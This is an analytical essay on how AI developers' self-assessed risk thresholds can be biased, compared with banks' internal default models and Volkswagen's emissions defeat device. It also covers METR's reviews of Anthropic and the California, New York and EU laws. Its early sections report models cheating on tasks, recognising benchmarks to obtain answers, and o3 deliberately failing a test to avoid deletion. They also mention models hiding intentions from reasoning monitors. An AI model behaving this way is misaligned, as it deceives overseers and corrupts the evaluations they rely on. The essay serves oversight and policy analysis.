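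A week later, in a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, telling them that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while its predecessor's fell only from 57 to 53. The line also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so the result fits Hsu and Arnesen's finding that the purpose of a test matters more than the mere fact of one, though it seems at first to contradict it. peralice did the work in a couple of days and called it very tentative.

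Tests of ability can also err in either direction. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model recognised a web-search benchmark and obtained its answers, which makes a score too high. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found the opposite in 2025 when they gave OpenAI's o3 a chemistry test with a note that threatened high scorers with deletion. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, the model worked out the right answers and then deliberately failed the test. A safety trigger also penalises a high score. Here the penalty influenced the model itself, so an honest developer could have reported the low score without knowing it was wrong.

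Testers don't yet have a reliable way to correct for this. *A Calibrated Instrument* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give any verdict on a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the test. Declining was honest, but a trigger also needs a rule for what happens when there is no verdict. If the developer may treat a missing verdict as a pass, a model that is good at spotting tests becomes easier to release.

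### When AI produces the evidence

AI systems increasingly help write the tests, mark the answers and review the transcripts. The UK AI Security Institute used an automated monitor to search test transcripts for cheating, because models produce far more text than people can read. The Institute revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against cases that staff had found by hand. It described its results as lower bounds on the amount of cheating, since the monitor may miss some cases.

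A hand-checked sample allows a rough correction to a monitor's count. Suppose a monitor reports 30 cases of cheating, and it caught 60 per cent of the cases that staff found by hand. The true number is then about 30 ÷ 0.6, or 50. This assumes the cases staff found are as easy for the monitor to spot as the rest. The subtlest cases may escape both the monitor and the staff, in which case the corrected figure is still too low.

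Using a closely related model to mark the tested model adds to the problem. Both may have the same blind spots, in which case averaging ten rounds of marking won't remove the error. A model could in principle also tamper with the evidence deliberately. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four models as coding assistants inside an AI laboratory and found no confirmed sabotage of safety research. This is mildly reassuring, but the models included Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, which are much weaker than the models now doing research at the leading companies.

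### Comparing the signals

A trigger for automated AI research could use several kinds of evidence, and each can change while the real risk stays the same.

| Signal | How it could fall | How it could rise |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Testers allow fewer attempts or leave out a tool | Answers leak into the training data |
| Staff survey | Staff get used to the tools and expect more of them | New tools impress staff more than they help |
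| Measured speedup | The company compares itself with a faster baseline | Testers choose tasks that happen to suit AI |
| Share of work automated | Staff record AI drafts as their own work | AI takes over many trivial tasks |
| Expert risk estimate | The company picks optimistic experts or withholds bad news | A frightening incident sways the experts |

Outsiders can rerun many benchmarks on a released model, which gives benchmarks one advantage over the other signals. They can't do this with a model the company uses only internally, though such a model may matter most to the company's research.

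Surveys are cheap and cover work that no benchmark includes, but they are probably the easiest signal for a company to influence, since it can change the wording or the choice of participants. Chan and colleagues point out that staff may also stop counting a task as part of their job once AI does all of it. A survey could then miss the tasks that AI has fully automated.

A controlled trial that compares people working with and without AI measures the speedup more objectively, but such trials are slow and expensive, and their results depend on the participants' skill. A company can instead track how much less computing power it needs each year to reach a given score. Chan and colleagues note that this measure doesn't show why efficiency improved, so the company would still have to estimate how much of the gain came from AI.

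The share of work automated depends on what counts as a unit of work. If AI writes 95 per cent of the code but people still choose every experiment, the share is 95 per cent by lines of code and perhaps much less by importance. The number of researchers is easier to check but can mislead, because researchers become more valuable while they still have to direct the AI. A company might therefore keep hiring researchers until it no longer needs them.

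Of these signals, only expert estimates address the risk itself, and experts can take into account a weak test or a suspicious baseline. But because their estimates depend on judgment, they are also the hardest to verify. Two honest experts with the same evidence may put the risk at 1 per cent and 20 per cent, and the company can lower the average by replacing the second with someone less worried.

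Chan and colleagues recommend using several metrics together because each has different weaknesses. Comparing metrics also makes manipulation easier to notice. For example, if a company's benchmark scores hardly change while its spending on computing power for AI researchers triples, the company should explain the mismatch.

Anthropic and OpenAI publish some figures on staff productivity and on how often people have to step in when AI agents do research. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that neither company has proposed a level at which these figures would trigger limits. That may make the figures more trustworthy, because nobody at either company yet has to delay a model when a figure is too high.

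## Banks and carmakers that measured themselves

Between 2008 and 2012, Germany's largest banks estimated the risk of default on two sets of business loans. A higher estimate meant that the bank had to hold more capital against the first set, but not yet against the second. Economists later compared both sets of estimates with the defaults that followed, to test whether estimates become less trustworthy when high ones cost the bank money.

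### How banks came to set their own requirements

A bank funds its loans partly with borrowed money, such as deposits, and partly with capital, which comes from shareholders and absorbs losses. Deposit insurance and the prospect of a bailout give banks a reason to hold less capital than is good for the public, so regulators set a minimum.

The first international standard, agreed in Basel in 1988, put loans into a few broad categories with a fixed requirement for each. Banks therefore had a reason to choose the riskier loans in a category, which earned more and needed no extra capital. Basel II, introduced in 2007, let banks use their own models to estimate the chance that a borrower would default within a year. A standard formula converts that chance into a risk weight, and then

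required capital = size of loan × risk weight × 8 per cent

Under the fixed rule, an unsecured loan of €1 million to a company has a risk weight of 100 per cent and requires €80,000 of capital. A bank that uses its own model and puts the chance of default at 0.38 per cent gets a weight of 65 per cent and needs €52,000. At 0.54 per cent, it would need about €61,000. Nobody can tell from one borrower which estimate was right, but the lower one requires about €9,000 less capital.

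Supervisors had to approve each model before a bank could use it for this purpose. The bank had to show that it had already relied on the model for at least three years and, after approval, had to check it against actual defaults every year. AI developers' tests receive much less supervision under the developers' own frameworks.

### Predicted and actual defaults in Germany

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) uses the German central bank's register of large loans. Of the 1,603 banks in the sample, 45 adopted the model-based approach. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, so for several years the same bank had some loans under the model-based approach and others still under the fixed rule. The bank estimated default risk for both sets of loans.

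| Loans at the 45 banks, 2008–2012 | Average predicted default rate | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate determines the capital requirement | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Estimate does not yet affect the requirement | 2.6% | 2.2% |

The financial crisis can't easily explain the low estimates, because the same banks slightly overestimated defaults where their estimates had no effect on capital. Estimates that did affect capital were also too low in every year of the sample, including the recovery. The approved models were slightly better than the others at identifying which borrowers would default, but they underestimated the overall default rate. A test could likewise rank AI models correctly but place all of them too far below a threshold.

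The two sets of loans might still have differed in other ways, so Behn and colleagues also looked at companies that borrowed from two of these banks in the same year, once under each rule. Both banks estimated the chance that the company would default, but the estimates that determined capital were 22 to 29 per cent lower than those that did not.

Banks underestimated defaults most where a low estimate helped them most. Banks with less capital to spare gave lower estimates of default risk for the same borrower. In the quarter of loans that banks rated safest, where a small cut in the estimate lowers required capital most, they predicted a default rate of 0.06 per cent and the actual rate was 0.53 per cent. If the formula had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for the unsecured part of all their loans under the model-based approach, 76 per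 cent more than they had to hold. The quarter rated safest accounted for €24.4 billion of that.

Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of outright fraud. The shortfall came mainly from new loans. Estimates for existing loans didn't change significantly when a portfolio moved to the new rule, and supervisors would have noticed if they had. Banks may have left out unfavourable information that depends on judgement, such as a loan officer's suspicion that a company's managers are weak.

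A more innocent explanation resembles the optimizer's curse. The bank that is most optimistic about a company may offer it the best terms and win its business, so the register fills with estimates that are too low. Behn and colleagues accept that this may have happened, but point out that the banks charged higher interest on the loans they reported as safer. The interest figures cover only a small part of the sample, but they suggest that the banks knew more about the risk than their estimates showed.

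Supervisors missed the problem partly because they examined each model separately. At the average rates, a model covering 500 loans would predict about 9 defaults and 13 would occur, a difference that could easily be bad luck. Across the roughly 238,000 yearly loan records in the study, the same rates mean about 4,200 predicted defaults and 6,200 actual ones, which is too large a difference to be bad luck.

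In the United States, Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, also found that among banks that had jointly lent to the same borrower, those with less capital reported lower risk. Across whole portfolios, they found differences of up to one percentage point in the estimated chance of default. But Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, found that nine large American banks gave widely varying estimates for shared loans, while only a few were consistently high or low. Much of the variation between banks may therefore be honest disagreement, and a single low estimate is weak evidence of bias.

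### A floor under the models

Regulators responded by limiting how much a bank could gain from its own models. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Finalising Basel III* (2017) sets an output floor. A bank's total risk-weighted assets (its loans and other assets, each multiplied by a risk weight) cannot fall below 72.5 per cent of the total under the regulators' standard weights.

Suppose a bank makes only unsecured loans like those in the safest quarter of the German sample, and the standard weight is 100 per cent.

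| Basis of the requirement | Capital per €100 lent |
|---|---|
| Standard weight | €8.00 |
| Bank's own default estimates | €1.90 |
| Same formula with actual default rates | €6.10 |
| Output floor (72.5% of €8.00) | €5.80 |

The floor brings the requirement close to the right figure without anyone having to prove that the bank's model is wrong.

The same table shows why banks objected. If the bank's estimates had been correct, €1.90 would have been enough, and the floor would have tripled its requirement unnecessarily. The floor would also give the bank a reason to replace its safest borrowers with riskier ones who pay more, a flaw the 1988 rules shared. Euromoney's *Bankers welcome final Basel III rules through gritted teeth* reported that many bankers regretted the regulators' move away from internal ratings. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision itself agrees that internal models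 should measure risk more accurately than standard weights. According to Euromoney's *Banks breathe a little sigh of relief as Basel III is completed*, disagreement over the level of the floor delayed the agreement by a year.

A floor catches only large understatements. In the German data, the average risk weight was 49 per cent for loans under the banks' models and about 62 per cent for those still under the fixed rule. If the two sets of loans were otherwise similar, the models produced risk weights about 80 per cent as high as the standard ones, which is above the floor. A typical bank could have kept underestimating its defaults by a third without reaching the floor. European Union law also applies the floor mainly to a banking group as a whole, as EY's *Output floor* explains, so cautious estimates in one part of a group can offset optimistic ones in another.

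### Volkswagen's two modes

To sell a car in the United States, carmakers had to send the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) the results of a standard emissions test. In this test, the car runs on rollers in a laboratory and follows a published sequence of speeds.

In 2006 Volkswagen supervisors realised that they could not design a diesel engine that would meet the coming limit on nitrogen oxides, which harm health, and still attract enough American buyers. According to a statement of facts that Volkswagen agreed with the US Department of Justice, its engineers wrote software that recognised the published speed sequence used in emissions tests. The software ran the car in a mode that met the limit during a test and switched to one with much weaker emissions controls on the road. Some engineers objected, but a supervisor decided to go ahead and told them, in substance, not to get caught.

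By 2012 parts were failing in some of the cars. Engineers suspected that the software was leaving cars in test mode on the road, which put too much strain on the exhaust system. They made the software better at detecting tests by having it check the steering wheel, which nobody turns during a test on rollers. Volkswagen installed this version in cars it had already sold and told their owners that the update was an improvement.

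The researchers who exposed the gap weren't looking for such software. For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them around California. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted nitrogen oxides, depending on the route, and another 5 to 20 times. Both met the limit in the state regulator's laboratory. The third car generally met it on the road too, except in the hills. The report didn't name the makers, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later identified the two worst cars as Volkswagens. The researchers received about $69,000 for the project, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

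Their measurements revealed a problem but not its cause. For more than a year, regulators asked increasingly specific questions while Volkswagen supervisors offered false explanations and supposed repairs. The company admitted using the software in September 2015. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, about 590,000 cars in the United States had the software, and some emitted up to 40 times the limit. Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three crimes and pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion.

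### Europe takes the test onto the road

Other diesel cars also passed their laboratory tests but polluted much more on the road. The ICCT (2017), the research group that commissioned the American tests, reported that diesel cars in eleven major markets emitted on average 2.3 times the legal limit in real driving. That average doesn't show how many makers cheated, because a predictable test lets a company meet the limit under test conditions and do little about emissions in other conditions. The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, blamed both weak test procedures and weak enforcement.

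The Commission had begun work on road tests before the Volkswagen scandal. According to DieselNet's *EU*, a guide to the European rules, carmakers had to measure emissions on public roads with portable instruments and report them from 2016. From September 2017, new types of car also had to stay within a road limit, initially set at 2.1 times the laboratory limit. This multiple later fell to 1.43 and then to 1.10. If the laboratory limit is 80 milligrams per kilometre, a car could at first emit 168 on the road, then 114 and finally 88.

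The later multiples allow for error in the portable instruments, and regulators reduced the allowance as the instruments improved. The Commission's researchers reviewed more than 550 tests before recommending one such reduction. An EU court had meanwhile ruled that the Commission lacked the authority to add such allowances to a limit set by legislators, though it did not question the technical need for them.

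Carmakers must publish their road results, and since 2019 the checks have also covered cars already in use. In a statement carried in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Clean Mobility*, the Commission credits road testing with a major fall in emissions from new types of car. The Commission is judging its own policy, but DieselNet reports that the tests forced carmakers to fit sturdier emission controls. A trip counts only if it meets set conditions, including limits on how much the car climbs, so a car may still pollute more outside those conditions.

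### What carries over to AI

The German banks seem to me a better guide to AI developers than Volkswagen is. A self-assessed measurement can come out too low through many small choices by people who know which answer costs their employer less, without anyone writing cheating software, and even when a supervisor has approved the method. If AI developers behave like the banks, the bias will be largest at those with a finished model close to a threshold, as it was at banks with little capital to spare.

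Outsiders can check a company's reports to its supervisor against what it tells people when its money depends on being right. A bank loses money if it overestimates a borrower's safety when setting the interest rate, so outsiders can compare the rates it charges with the risks it reports. Similarly, Anthropic was more open about its acceleration in its share prospectus than in its public Risk Report.

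The road tests are harder to copy for AI. Researchers could drive an ordinary Volkswagen without the company's permission, but they would need a developer's permission to test a model it uses only internally. Emissions also have an agreed unit, whereas a model's measured ability depends on how testers draw it out. And AI models can learn to recognise a test without anyone intending it, while Volkswagen's engineers had to program their cars to do so.

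The biggest difference is that economists could compare the banks' forecasts with what happened, because thousands of German companies defaulted. Suppose that an AI developer puts the yearly chance of its models causing a catastrophe at 0.1 per cent. Ten years without a catastrophe would have a probability of about 99 per cent if that estimate is right, and about 90 per cent if the true figure is 1 per cent. A clean record therefore gives outsiders almost no evidence about which figure is correct, and they can't wait for a catastrophe to find out.

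Bank regulators faced a mild version of this problem with borrowers that rarely default, such as large companies and other banks. The Basel Committee concluded that nobody could model some of these risks reliably, and it restricted banks' use of their own models for those risks. The same reasoning would give AI developers the least discretion over the most catastrophic risks. But bank regulators could fall back on standard weights and base their floor on them. AI regulators have no comparable measure of catastrophic risk, so any floor for an AI trigger would need a different basis.

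Some AI thresholds are easier to check. Anthropic declared that it had met its AI R&D threshold partly because of a forecast about future models, and those models will eventually be tested. If Anthropic published the forecast with a date and a number, outsiders could compare it with the results a year later, much as Behn and colleagues did with the banks. But they would have only a handful of models to check rather than thousands of loans, and Anthropic would already have acted on the forecast.

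## Outside review and who controls it

Bank supervisors could refuse to approve a bank's model, and the researchers who exposed Volkswagen could test its cars without asking the company. METR has neither advantage when it reviews Anthropic, and it sees internal evidence only if the company agrees to show it. To contradict a developer, a reviewer needs evidence that the developer would not have chosen to publish, and the freedom to publish conclusions that the developer dislikes. The terms of METR's access to evidence and its freedom to publish have changed from one review to the next.

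### What METR could see and publish

| METR's review | Evidence METR saw | Time | What readers could not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage pilot, October 2025 | Unredacted report, draft internal review, written answers, one formal staff interview | 20 August to 28 October | A few technical details, which METR agreed to leave out |
| Automated research, May 2026 | Survey details, examples of the model's mistakes, some monitoring results, material from an earlier review | Published about three months after Anthropic's report | The mistakes and the monitoring results |
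| Misalignment, October 2026 | The internal Risk Report only | Published 67 days after the public Risk Report | Anthropic removed nothing from the review |
| Acceleration, November 2026 | Internal benchmark scores, training data, forecasts, about fifteen interviews | 12 August to 29 October | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

In the pilot, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, harmful actions a model takes on its own that help bring about a later catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers asked Anthropic to complete an assurance checklist, a list of assumptions for the company to confirm or deny. One assumption was that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would silently reduce its skill at AI research. A company would have to lie to hide an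 awkward fact that the checklist covers, whereas it could leave the same fact out of a report without lying.

METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, and got permission to interview staff who had not read them. It had done only one such interview by the time it published, and that interview revealed no substantial inconsistencies. METR couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of effective compute.

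A nondisclosure agreement gave Anthropic the right to check METR's text before publication. METR understood informally that the check was meant to prevent leaks, not to approve METR's conclusions, and Anthropic made no changes to the text.

METR's May 2026 *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covered the staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6. It also drew on an earlier review, for which Anthropic had answered more than two dozen questions and shared five passages it had cut from the public text. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave new unpublished evidence out of its report.

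METR had much less material for its October 2026 review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based solely on the internal version of the August report and describes itself as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto its publication or redact any part of it, but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments. But a veto can matter even if unused, because reviewers who expect one may soften their drafts. The public might also never hear of a review that the company had blocked.

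Jurkovic and colleagues had agreed to their terms before Anthropic offered better ones. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that the six people had company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic could still require some redactions. 春夏冬 reported in the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026) that Anthropic no longer had a veto over METR's risk analyses.

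METR's November assessment of acceleration involved deeper access than any of the others. Bot Mutiny reported that METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions. But Brinsa notes that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. It therefore had to rely on the company's records of what those models could do.

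Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether a finding depended on the redacted material. METR used this right in a table listing the important evidence it could and could not discuss. These terms improve on the October ones because readers at least know which conclusions they are taking on trust.

### Independence and authority

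In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed embedding evaluators in AI companies and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answered "No," arguing that METR has too few staff and isn't independent, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants.

METR's November assessment of one of the largest AI companies in the world, for example, took a little over six person-months of staff time.

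Gyges quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's RSP required a reviewing organisation to have no financial interest in the company. It also barred the reviewers and their managers from having relatives, partners or housemates there. These rules don't cover ordinary friendships, which are probably the most common tie in a small field.

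METR's record offers some reassurance. In May it called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, and in November it wrote that Anthropic might have crossed a threshold that the company had publicly said it had not reached. But in the pilot and both reviews, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low. Nobody has yet seen what happens when METR concludes that an Anthropic model is too dangerous to use. Gyges is right that METR could not make Anthropic act on such a finding, whereas a bank supervisor can make a bank act.

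### When Anthropic must seek a review

Under version 3.0, Anthropic promises to "work toward" outside review of its Risk Reports in general, but requires a full review only when a report both covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted".

A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it could replace a large, first-rate research group, or speed one up enormously, in a field such as weapons development or AI. For now, Anthropic considers only AI research and uses the same test as its AI R&D threshold. A report is significantly redacted if someone who reads only the public version could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with its conclusions.

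This makes the rule circular. A main use of outside review would be to check Anthropic's judgment that its models fall short of the threshold, but Anthropic has to invite a reviewer only after it decides that a model reaches it. If it wrongly decides that none does, it has no obligation to invite the reviewer who might have caught the mistake.

The condition about redaction is less circular. Any one of the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can declare a report significantly redacted. The trust can appoint a majority of Anthropic's board, and its members have no financial stake in the company, so it has the least reason of the four to protect the company's revenue. Anthropic also consults the trust when choosing reviewers and when changing the policy, and sends it each Risk Report with the internal reviewers' feedback.

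But under version 3.0 the trust can't declare a model highly capable. If Anthropic concludes that no model qualifies, a full review isn't compulsory, even if the trust finds the report significantly redacted. The trust has more power through the board, because the directors it appoints can demand a review that the policy doesn't require. That route is slow for a report that comes out every three to six months.

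The rule also lets the reviewer in a compulsory review publish anything except confidential information, including complaints about how Anthropic behaved during the review. Anthropic must hand over the report with nothing removed except what the law or its legal rights require. The October reviewers worked under a veto instead. Anthropic had stated in August that its acceleration factor was below 2. By its own account, it therefore had no highly capable model and, if the rule still had its February form, no duty to offer anyone better terms. It deserves some credit for inviting METR anyway.

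Since February, Anthropic has rewritten the AI R&D threshold that the definition of a highly capable model was meant to match. If the two still match, the higher threshold it set in July also makes compulsory reviews rarer. Anthropic named no highly capable model in the declaration of 10 November, so the declaration doesn't clearly bring the rule into force either.

### The evidence Anthropic withheld

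Anthropic told METR that the redactions in the November assessment were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but gave the same reason for them and argued that the details were commercially sensitive. METR recorded this reasoning without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

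The concern is serious. METR saw data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and the computing power used for each, and a rival could learn from these data which methods were working. Publishing them could therefore speed up AI progress, which would be counterproductive if the worry is that progress is too fast. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions, but accepted them as necessary to get the report at all.

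The same reasoning is much weaker for conclusions. Anthropic's August Risk Report had left out the company's own statement that it might plausibly be above a factor of 2. Publishing that statement wouldn't have helped a rival train anything. Reports can also include useful evidence without giving away methods. In the spring of 2026, METR studied AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* stated that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions had been redacted. That study covered a different danger, though, so its evidence may have been less sensitive.

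The redactions are a bigger problem because, by METR's account, much of the evidence it had seen had "multiple plausible interpretations", and both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine them. Other experts with the same data might have reached a different figure. Six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra had made a broader version of this argument, in a personal capacity, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra pointed out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Auditors can check a company's accounts in private because their profession has agreed on what correct accounts look like, but AI evaluators have no such standard. Cotra doubts that they can develop one if the public has to rely on opaque judgements.

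Some people therefore want lawmakers to see the parts withheld from the public. Mowshowitz urged the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full report, an idea he credits to the journalist Kelsey Piper. In Britain, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked Anthropic for the unredacted report on 27 November.

Anthropic refused a week later. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not share the omitted information because it was so sensitive. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continued to assess.

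The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day that Anthropic's reason for not publishing the material did not justify withholding it from a committee that would read it in confidence (Byrne, 2026). He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne's argument seems the stronger one, since Anthropic had already shown the material to METR without publishing it. Anthropic could still object that each new reader adds some risk of a leak, and that politicians may be less practised than METR at guarding technical secrets. Letting the committee read the report under supervision would address much of that objection.

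### What staff can report

Employees can know things that a reviewer might not think to ask about. Under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic shares unredacted Risk Reports with its regular-clearance staff, who can object if they think the public version leaves out too much. They can also report possible breaches of the policy anonymously, either to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who doesn't report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board gets a quarterly summary of all these complaints.

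Anthropic also promises to protect whistleblowers from retaliation, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. But it investigates their reports itself and says only that it "may" tell the public about a serious breach. An outside firm is to check about once a year whether Anthropic followed the main procedures in its policy. The firm would notice a missing Risk Report, but its task doesn't include judging whether a Risk Report's conclusions were right.

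During the 2025 pilot, METR asked whether any employee had blown the whistle over the sabotage report or the documents it relied on. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of non-compliance related to sabotage risks. That could mean nothing was wrong or nobody felt able to speak, and METR couldn't tell which from its single interview.

Employees who talk to an outside evaluator may also fear for their jobs. Suppose a developer dismisses a safety researcher for mishandling sensitive information, and the researcher answers that talking to the evaluator was part of the job. Both could be partly right, because the researcher may have sent the evaluator something that company rules forbid sharing, and the company may have enforced a genuine rule more strictly because it found the researcher's views inconvenient. Outsiders couldn't tell what had happened without knowing what the researcher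 told the evaluator and had permission to share. Either way, other employees would have reason to tell an evaluator less than they know. Written permission would reduce their fear. In the 2025 pilot, for example, Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal Slack and allowed METR to contact them and other employees privately.

### Which checks changed a published claim

The pilot has the clearest example of a reviewer changing what a developer published. Anthropic monitors the reasoning its models write out before answering, partly to catch bad intentions. If training penalises a model for what it writes in that reasoning, the model may learn to hide such intentions, making the monitoring less useful. Anthropic at first told METR that this kind of training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that this might not have been true, and revised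 parts of its report before publishing it.

Anthropic also added information about how Opus 4 and 4.1 differed from earlier models, at METR's suggestion. METR's draft review had listed 23 problems with the report, six of them significant. The published review listed 12, three of them significant, although a few of the 12 were new.

METR had less effect on the reports that followed. In March 2026, METR (2026) published reviews of two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 and expected the company to update the public text. In May it published two reviews of the Risk Report, one of the version it first received and one that took account of expected corrections, including to the miscounted survey answer. METR advised readers to use the first review because it records what Anthropic originally wrote. These reviews could lead to corrections, but they came after Opus 4.6 went on sale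 in February.

The October review is not known to have changed anything in the August Risk Report. In November, 83 days after Anthropic published a statement that it was below its threshold, METR said publicly that the company might have been over it in July. Five days later, Anthropic declared the threshold met. METR's findings may have prompted that declaration, though Anthropic gave other reasons for it.

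METR had far deeper access in November than in the pilot, so access alone doesn't explain the difference. In the pilot it saw drafts, which Anthropic could still change without retracting anything. The compulsory procedure in version 3.0 loses much of this advantage. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report before it goes to the board and the trust. The outside reviewer may receive it up to a week after the board and the trust do, and then has 30 days to comment. Anthropic wrote that it would try to have the outside review finished before the board and the trust begin theirs, and that it might require this later.

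## Laws that enforce rules the developer writes

METR depends on Anthropic for access and can't make the company act on a finding. Governments can compel both access and action, and California, New York and the European Union have each given safety frameworks some legal force. But all three let the developer decide most of what its framework contains.

### How SB 53 works

Under the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer is one that also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties fall on large developers. A smaller frontier developer, such as a start-up with few customers, must report serious incidents and publish basic facts about its model, but it needn't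 write a framework.

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework covering ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, security and internal use. The duty to comply makes the company's promises legally binding, and it was the basis for the allegation against OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex. But the law sets no capability threshold of its own. The developer must describe how it "approaches" each subject, and it could arguably meet that requirement by writing that it judges every model case by case.

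The framework must address catastrophic risks, meaning foreseeable risks that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The harm must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Faster AI research isn't on that list, so a developer could probably leave an AI R&D threshold out of its legal framework.

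| Event | Deadline for the developer | Who sees the information |
|---|---|---|
| It releases a new or substantially modified model | On or before release | The public |
| It materially changes its framework | 30 days | The public |
| It discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| An incident puts people in imminent danger | 24 hours | A suitable authority, such as the police |
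| It assesses catastrophic risk from its own use of its models | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that it sets | The Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |

California's rule on changes does little to prevent drift. A developer must publish the new text and "a justification for that modification", but it can do so a month after the change, and no one has to accept the justification. Anthropic's critics had eight days' notice of the insider footnote before Claude Opus 4 came out, but California's rule would not have required any notice before the release.

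Each developer also explains in its framework when it considers a model modified enough to need a new report, so Google can largely settle the question about Deep Think for itself.

The theft of a model's weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only once it leads to death or injury. The Hugging Face breach is not known to have hurt anyone, so it probably qualifies only if the models deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

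Developers may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe and justify what they removed and keep the original for five years. An investigator could later check whether a redaction hid a method or an awkward conclusion.

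The whistleblower rules are stronger than the rest. They protect staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents and report a serious danger, or a breach of the law, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. The listed recipients do not include outside evaluators such as METR, so this part of the law does not protect an employee who reports to one.

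A developer that breaks these rules, or "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can sue to recover it. An earlier version of the bill would have required large developers to get yearly outside audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the law.

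### New York and the European Union

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. Before it was signed, the bill had a narrower standard of harm than California's. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's actions, and the developer must not have been reasonably able to prevent it. The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice binds only companies that sign it, but signing is a recognised way to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act.

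| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the threshold? | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Who checks? | The Attorney General, if a breach comes to light | The state's Attorney General and a new office in its financial regulator | The European Commission's AI Office |
| What must a developer do to weaken its framework? | Publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days | Publish the new text | Send the AI Office the new text, with a log of changes and reasons, within five working days |

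The AI Office has an advantage over both American states because it sees the framework without redactions. But none of the three systems requires a developer to get permission before weakening its framework. European bank supervisors, by contrast, had to approve a bank's model before it could affect the bank's capital.

### Anthropic's two documents

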